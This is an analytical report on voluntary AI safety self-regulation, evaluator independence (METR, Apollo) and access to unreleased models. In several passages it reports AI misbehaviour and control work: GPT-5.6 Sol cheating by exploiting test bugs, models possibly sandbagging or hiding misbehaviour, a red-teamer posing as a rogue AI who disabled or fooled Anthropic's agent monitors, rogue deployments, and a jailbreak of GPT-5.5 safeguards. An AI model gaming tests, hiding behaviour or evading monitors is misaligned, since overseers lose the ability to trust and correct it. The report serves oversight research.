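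King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, then calculated how far each facility's emissions were above or below the norm for its size and line of business. About 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, but the difference was small, about a ninth of the typical spread in yearly improvement between companies. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, though that comparison relies only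 on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members, and may or may not have slowed them down.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began cutting theirs faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards companies outside it and so shielded its members from that attention.

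They also list reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier than they were. The study covered a single case and did not measure accidents, which other parts of the programme were meant to prevent. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* says that, according to a federal government report, the research had a direct role in improving the programme.

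Responsible scaling policies resemble the early version of Responsible Care in that developers write their own thresholds, judge their own results and face no penalty from other signatories. They also share a reputation, since one company's disaster would probably bring rules for all of them. But a handful of AI developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies can, and Anthropic's early policy named specific safeguards, while the chemical codes didn't specify what result companies had to achieve.

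Outsiders have a much harder time checking AI companies, though. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions each year. No comparable yearly data exist for the risk a model creates. If an AI pledge had as little effect as Responsible Care seems to have had, researchers might be unable to tell.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

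American nuclear power companies had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that assesses how its members run their plants. King and Lenox draw on Joseph Rees, who studied the industry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His detailed study covered only this industry and, unlike the chemical research, did not compare members with non-members.

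INPO had a sanction that the chemical association lacked. Twice it gave its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could then inspect for itself. In one of these cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The industry's own inspectors did the everyday work, but everyone knew that a company that ignored them could lose the right to run its plant.

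It also helped that few companies were involved and that regulation reduced economic competition between them. An operator could spend an extra year on safety without fearing that a rival would take its customers, and it lost little by sharing what it learned.

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and to some extent they share a fate, since a catastrophe at one could bring severe restrictions on the rest. But they compete directly, and each would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. An independent evaluator such as METR could inspect the models instead. But if it found a serious danger and the developer ignored its warning, it could not report the developer to a licensing authority with powers like those of a nuclear regulator, because neither the United States nor Britain has one for AI models.

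## Whether evaluators who write policies with developers stay independent

An evaluator that can neither order a shutdown nor report a developer to someone who can has to rely on people believing what it publishes. METR's history makes it harder for METR to be believed, because it helped invent responsible scaling policies (RSPs), still offers developers help writing them, and since 2025 has reviewed reports in which a developer assesses the danger of its own models. An accountant who designed a client's bookkeeping rules and then audited the books would face questions about his independence, even if he were honest.

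### How the model policy came about

In September 2023 METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about responsible scaling policies (RSPs). It referred readers to statements by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Politicians were therefore already discussing the idea when METR published. METR thanked Christiano and Karnofsky, as well as Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had worked with METR to "develop and pitch" the idea. METR was thus promoting a policy it wanted companies to adopt before it began reviewing what they did with it.

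METR asked for five components and supplied sample wording for each:

- Limits: which observations about a model's abilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be.
- Protections: which of the company's current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the company will promptly catch early warnings that a model is reaching the limits.
- Response: whether the company is prepared to pause, and to handle dangerous models with enough caution, if a model passes the limits and safeguards can't quickly catch up.
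- Accountability: how the company makes sure it carries out its commitments, how others can verify this and criticise it, and how the company avoids rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

Only the last component gives outsiders a role, and it is fairly weak. METR wanted "opportunities for third-party critique", which a company could provide by publishing a document and reading the replies. METR expected third-party audits, industry standards and regulation to come over time.

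Before using METR's escape clause, a developer had to believe that its rivals' scaling posed unacceptably high risks, and to have exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It had to keep working with governments towards immediate limits on all developers, itself included. It also had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It had to say that its own systems were part of the danger, and could not describe that danger as a hypothetical future one.

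This duty of candour separates the clause from an ordinary loophole, since few executives would want to send that letter to a government. In 2026, though, Karnofsky thought the wording relied too heavily on tests showing clearly when the danger had become severe, and on policymakers being willing to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. He would now tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk. A company could then use the clause more honestly in uncertain cases, but it would also have to admit less about the danger.

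In its October 2023 edit, METR clarified that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. The edit also responded to some readers' worry that people would consider conditional pauses as good as an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve an immediate one globally and reliably. METR added that its staff held differing views on regulation and pauses, and it kept a link to the original text. The edit is modest evidence that people other than developers could influence how METR presented its idea.

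### From adviser to reviewer

METR has continued to help developers with their policies. Its *Published company policies* lists the policies developers have adopted and warns that inclusion is not an endorsement. METR also offers two example frameworks, one for developers not yet at the frontier, and describes both as illustrations, not recommendations. It invites frontier developers considering a policy to get in touch. It has analysed what twelve published policies have in common, and updated the analysis in December 2025.

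An index and a list of common features help outsiders compare companies, as METR had hoped, but do not rank them. An organisation that wants companies to ask for its advice has some reason to avoid ranking them, although METR may also simply think that someone else should do the grading.

METR now describes the policy work as something it did "previously", when it "prototyped" an approach that many developers have since built on. Its stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems, and how well safeguards work. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, gives a similar reason in an edited interview, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, saying she doesn't think the world understands what is happening with AI but thinks it should. METR's emphasis has moved from writing rules to gathering evidence, but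 according to its *Featured Research*, it still advises developers and governments on risk assessment, and has advised developers on their safety policies.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a 2024 post, METR said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had tested both under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that those findings would affect a release. METR called this work informal pilots or research collaborations, and said the work did not provide "meaningful oversight".

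By late 2025 METR was publishing reviews of developers' own reasoning. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model deliberately undermines the people relying on it. A second review followed in March 2026, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating AI research, and in October and November it reviewed two sections of the August report. It had also made recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for its gpt-oss models and published what OpenAI did in response.

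A published review is much closer to an audit than a confidential pilot is, because readers can see where the reviewer disagrees with the company. It also makes METR's earlier role more of a problem, because readers are supposed to rely on its review of a risk report, whereas METR did not encourage outsiders to rely on its judgement of GPT-4 in 2023.

### Three ways to lose independence

If METR helped design a company's approach, it has a stake in that approach working. It could criticize the company harshly for testing a model badly and still be slow to conclude that the tests can't support the decisions the company bases on them. Nothing in METR's published record proves that this has happened. In January 2025 it even published an argument that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, although such testing was a large part of its own work.

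Evaluators depend more directly on developers for access. METR lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. It did the other three without company involvement, all on the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR has mostly assessed the leading American models in partnership with their developers or not assessed them at all.

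The need for access to models would put pressure on an evaluator even if it cared only about public safety. Suppose it finds a moderate problem and believes that harsh criticism would lead the developer to deny it access to the next model, where it might find a severe one. It can then persuade itself that mild wording protects the public better. This can happen without any offer or threat, and a rule against taking money would not prevent it.

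The visible evidence of evaluators' independence is mildly reassuring. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic still shared later risk reports with METR. But Anthropic had invited METR to look for these weaknesses and could presumably fix them. A company can forgive an evaluator for publishing such findings more easily than for concluding that it should not have released a model. Outsiders also can't count the criticisms that an evaluator softened or left out.

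The third difficulty is the personal connections between METR and Anthropic. Karnofsky, who has family ties to Anthropic and went to work there, led the rewriting of its policy. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then co-led, appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation. METR thanked both Karnofsky and Painter in 2023, and Painter is now METR's president. So METR is reviewing reports that Anthropic writes under a policy whose latest version comes largely from a former METR collaborator.

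The people who worried early about catastrophic AI risk were a small group, so some of these ties were probably unavoidable. The ties may even help a reviewer understand what a company means. But a reader who distrusts that whole group won't consider METR's opinion of Anthropic very independent, however careful METR is.

### Money, tokens and donors

METR defends its independence mainly by pointing to its funding. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, takes no compensation for risk assessments, and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its income comes from foundations, pooled funds and individual donors, plus a small amount from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

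METR accepts a large amount of free use of developers' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could withdraw this benefit, but with its present funding METR could probably pay for much of what it uses. It could not buy access to an unreleased model that a developer refuses to share, so it depends on developers more for access than for free use.

METR also says that accurate and impartial assessments of companies are its highest priority, and it commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the remaining ones in its reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", that cover METR's relationships with developers, policy work and funding as well as its access to models. Companies would share very little without such a policy, but it means that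 some of the dealings that could create a conflict may not be public, so outsiders may be unable to check them.

Independence from companies does not make an evaluator neutral. METR's Barnes wrote in 2026 that the world is likely on track to develop AI capable of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, quite possibly within a few years, and that any "reasonable" civilisation would go more slowly. Haggstrom (2026) quotes her statement with approval in *The situation we are in* and thinks it carries special weight because she sees the developers' work so closely. Someone who finds the danger exaggerated will instead conclude that METR and some of its donors expect to find danger. Her statement at least counts against the suspicion that METR keeps quiet to please its partners, since she also wrote that developers "aren't on top of the basics".

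Another evaluator, Apollo Research, has made nearly the opposite choice about payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from work on that developer. It argues that a thriving evaluation industry needs fair pay until better mechanisms exist.

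Apollo's rules prevent a company from buying one favourable result, but Apollo still has an incentive to win the next contract, the familiar weakness when companies pay their own auditors. METR's rules remove that incentive, but mean that charities pay for inspecting some of the world's richest companies. Charitable funding may not be enough as the work grows. Barnes described METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development", and said they were struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments requested.

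### Who chooses the reviewer

Even unpaid reviewers may lack independence if a company can pick the ones it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has unusually specific rules about who can review the company. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not hold any financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic rules out teams that could not survive, financially or in reputation, if it and other developers stopped working with them. It consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that it also briefs on risks.

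METR seems to pass these tests comfortably, but the tests barely address its particular history. The list of excluded relationships omits friends and former colleagues, and the list of conflicts omits having helped design the policy or advised the company on it. Anthropic presents the list as a minimum, so it could add a rule about past advice.

The terms of the review are better than those METR had in 2023. Reviewers see nearly all of the risk report, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic must hold a full review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for a full review at other times. Anthropic may also divide a report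 among several reviewers by subject, so any one reviewer might not assess the whole, and perhaps none will. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision about whether the risk assessment is adequate.

A company that can choose freely among honest evaluators can still mislead people. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that four evaluators each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious danger, and that their mistakes are independent. A company that hires one of them will get a false all-clear 20 per cent of the time. If it can hire all four in secret and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one missed the danger is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. A rule requiring companies to announce each review before it starts and publish the result would change this, but stricter ethics among the evaluators would not.

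In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They found that developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

### Separating advice, payment and judgement

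Miles Brundage, the lead writer of that proposal, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would impose cooling-off periods on people moving in either direction between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

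A cooling-off period for individuals would not quite cover METR's case, because METR can advise a developer and later review it without anyone changing jobs. A closer model is the American law that bars accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. The equivalent for AI would bar an organisation from reviewing a developer's reports for some years after advising that developer on its safety policy.

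This rule is attractive in principle, but a strict ban would currently exclude some of the few people who know how to review risk reports externally. Anthropic itself notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews. A weaker rule seems more practical for now. Different staff could do the advising and the reviewing, and each review could state what advice the organisation had given and to whom. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a suitable template, with entries for how the company selected the evaluator, conflicts of interest, pay and incentives, and the level of access.

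Evaluators' funding is probably easier to separate from developers than their advisory work is. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. A single company could then no longer punish an evaluator by ending its contract, but if the companies controlled the fund, they could still cut off an evaluator they all disliked. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* contains two useful safeguards against this: no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator, and companies should hold no seats on the evaluator's board. Fixed contributions over several years would also help.

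It is uncertain how much the industry would want such a fund to do. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as something developers can use "where appropriate" to complement their internal teams. This makes assessments a service for developers, who decide when they need it. An audit that a company can decline when the findings might be unwelcome gives the public much less assurance than a mandatory one.

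Brundage and colleagues also propose that evaluators set up an accreditation programme, with several tiers and specialties, so that buyers and officials could distinguish competent auditors from compliant ones. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee the programme, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

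Staff of METR and Apollo are listed as contributors to the proposal, though this does not mean that they or their employers endorse all of it. Evaluators are helping to write the rules for evaluators, much as developers helped to write the rules for developers, and in both cases there is a good reason to involve them, since they know the work. Government approval of the standards is meant to keep evaluators from writing rules that favor themselves, but it will do so only if officials have enough expertise of their own to reject a bad draft.

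Brundage and colleagues also rank audits in four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first level is the best current practice in AI. At the fourth, which they do not think anyone can yet achieve, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Even an auditor with no ties to the company can be wrong if the company chooses what the auditor sees.

State-run evaluators avoid some of these conflicts because taxpayers fund them and they do not need to win contracts. But AISI also tests models with the developers' agreement, and it partners with and funds METR, so it is not a wholly separate check. Its international network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has begun to write guidance for outside evaluators, whom it calls "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation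 and Science, 2026). To support trusted adoption, evaluators must also be willing to publish results that would discourage it.

None of these remedies gives an evaluator access to a model if the developer refuses. In its 2024 post, METR said that whether it expanded its work as an outside evaluator would depend partly on whether governments made access mandatory. A legal right of access would probably do more for METR's independence than any further rule about pay, because METR could publish a harsh review without worrying about losing access to the next model.

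## What voluntary access to unreleased models has provided

Neither the United States nor Britain requires developers to share unreleased models, so evaluators there have relied on what developers offer. That access has improved considerably since 2023, when an evaluator could at best expect an early login under a nondisclosure agreement. By October 2026, six METR staff had laptops and office space at Anthropic. There is much less evidence that any of this access has stopped or delayed a release.

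### From an early login to a desk in the building

At minimum, a developer can give testers its ordinary product a few days early, with the same refusals and filters that customers will get. Testers might then find an obvious flaw in the safeguards before the public does.

If the developer also supplies a version without safeguards, testers can compare the two to estimate how much safety depends on the safeguards. A flaw in the safeguards hardly matters if the model can do little harm without them, but if it could do great harm, they have to stop everyone who tries to get around them.

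Developers can also show evaluators a model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before answering. When a model fails a test, this reasoning may help evaluators tell whether the model was unable to do the task or deliberately underperformed.

An evaluator who is given a model without safeguards and can read its reasoning still sees only inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, or train it further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access opens the whole model, including the internal signals that produce an answer. Evaluators can use it to uncover dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses.

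Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. They think black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, while white-box access might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. By that standard, evaluators often have too little access to inform those release decisions.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with grey-box access could work out details of a model's design, and one who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do and giving them accounts that expire. These safeguards take staff time, which companies may not have to spare.

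Some access is to a company's internal information more than to its model. For METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by its stress-testing team, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). With material like this, a reviewer can check the company's argument as well as its model. OpenAI has given METR much less information, a formal assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which METR had to take on trust.

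Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can replace another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside a model, even for someone who knows everything about its training data. A large set of internal documents is also of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days.

### Agreements with governments

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) expected to be the first to benefit from the understanding on testing reached at Bletchley in 2023. But the understanding was not binding, and in 2024 journalists reported that companies were not giving AISI early access to their models.

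Private evaluators had little more access. METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in March 2024, and it was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. METR said that year that its early pilots had lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and MeriTalk reported that it has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the new agreements provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". Meta is the only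 company usually called a frontier developer that is missing from these two rounds.

CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers have given it models with reduced safeguards. That is far more than the early pilots produced. But outsiders can't tell from the count how long the testers had or what companies did with the results.

CAISI also has no statutory authority to demand a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* renames the centre but keeps voluntary agreements among its tasks. The renegotiated deals suggest that a new government can change the terms about as easily as a company can.

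Steady contact has practical advantages over a single test before launch, such as letting testers check whether a repair worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign with both governments' testers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that from May 2025, AISI used non-public tools to probe the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and OpenAI's Agent product every week.

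### Findings, repairs and launches

AISI did not get that chance with the final version of GPT-5.5, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes. The institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI nevertheless planned to offer a version to the general public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from unvetted users. AISI's experts found a general way round those safeguards after six hours of work.

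OpenAI says that it dealt with the problem and that, in its own tests, the launch version blocked every serious attack it had verified. AISI could not run the tests needed to check the final configuration, though testing was only partly skipped because it had tested an earlier one. Early access therefore led to a finding and, by OpenAI's account, a fix, but OpenAI released the model before anyone independent had confirmed that the fix worked. Transformer accepted that the model might be perfectly safe, since OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious users, but objected that the public had to take OpenAI's word for it.

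METR had more access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, as well as a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by exploiting bugs in the tests.

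The result therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted it as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which it had to get from OpenAI despite having unusually good access to the model.

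METR's conclusion gave OpenAI no reason to delay the model's release. If METR had reached the opposite conclusion, it could not have made OpenAI delay.

Outside review can also change a company's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review that anticipated the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This process seems to have improved Anthropic's account of the risk. But the reviews appeared in May, when customers were already using Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the argument covered.

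In these cases, the evaluators' findings never visibly changed whether or when a company released a model. They led to useful improvements in safeguards or reports. A company may have delayed a launch because a tester warned it, but confidentiality would keep that from the public.

Lack of time probably explains part of this. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed. But during a longer access period, a developer may change the model so much that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators saw. A developer willing to launch a little later could avoid this by giving evaluators a few days with the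 final version.

Coverage is also patchy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its published evaluations of individual models, and all those done in partnership with a developer were of OpenAI or Anthropic models. xAI has also given METR access, but the list includes no xAI models. It also includes no Anthropic models between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, although METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in between.

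More access would not fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the settings where researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, expects the problem to get worse as researchers move from testing single models to groups of agents, because each added part makes the results more variable.

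### What evaluators may tell the public

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR wrote that, for this reason, the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

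In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it robust.

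Four competitors gave METR access to their internal models within the same few weeks, which was probably the greatest benefit so far of keeping developers engaged. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the breadth of the work let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed before. It also prefers to assess companies at regular intervals, because a developer may be using a dangerous model internally long before it is ready to launch one.

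METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, which informed the report, would have been impossible from outside. The researcher, playing a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. METR thinks it would be very hard for a current model to do the same, because monitors can read its reasoning. According to METR, METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks in October on a similar exercise at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities.

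The companies had no right to approve the risk report, but they could remove or anonymise their own confidential information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material mattered greatly to its conclusions. A company could also drop out at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four named started and left.

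METR was open about what it had done to maintain good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices looks unreasonable alone. But METR and Karnofsky had hoped that outsiders would use comparisons between companies to put pressure on the laggards. One reader of the post commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

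### Evaluators inside the company

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol also exposed a limit of testing from outside. OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and told METR, which METR found reassuring because the company would probably have caught worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR wrote that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

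Amodei proposed something like this in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes him as saying that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the offer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had also called for mandatory testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models.

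Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, did little to show independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and had run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

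The right to publish was the hardest part of the talks. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the talks covered measures such as having company employees watch the embedded teams at work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies' fear is understandable, but a fact about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of the danger.

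In the same month, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who hear about the firings may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, and embedded evaluators depend heavily on talking with staff.

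Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR staff have tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and details of model architecture. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

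UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level scheme in which METR is so far the only evaluator on the top level. Evaluators on the middle level get less access but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. An evaluator may therefore have to earn Anthropic's trust before it can publish criticism of the company without its approval.

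Infobae reported that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. METR's team has similar access, but it can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank regulator can order a bank to change its conduct. Still, if the team thought a launch was unsafe, it could say so without permission, and Anthropic could then go ahead only over a public objection from people who had seen much of its evidence. This gives METR more influence over a release than any earlier evaluator had.

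OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four groups, and Mowshowitz examines these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

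The terms of access vary. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller.

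Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but he did not think it had kept Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots. The evaluators have no access to internal chat and can speak only to certain people, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an independent external auditor or evaluator.

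The three researchers OpenAI had fired also called the agreements a retreat, and said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. Their dispute with OpenAI is a reason to treat their account with some care. But OpenAI and the evaluators have published many of the terms, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, had accepted broader ones in its agreement with METR a month earlier.

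## Whether companies have kept the commitments they accepted

Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators is one of many safety promises that developers have made since 2023. Developers wrote or freely accepted these promises, so they have little excuse for breaking them. If they break them anyway, advocates who gave up the stricter demand got little in return.

### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

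In the most thorough check so far, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on all eight commitments. Scoring was difficult because the text never specified how much a company had to do. In the seventh commitment, for instance, companies agreed to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers turned this into four yes-or-no questions, one for each part. They did the same for the other commitments, which gave them 30 questions in total, all based on the original wording.

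A company got a point only if it had itself published adequate evidence by 31 December 2024. The researchers read companies' model documentation, research papers, blog posts and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately answered each question for each company, 480 answers in all, and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

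OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Anthropic got 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored about 50 per cent. Cohere, Adobe, Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI scored around 40, and Apple got 13. The average was 53 per cent.

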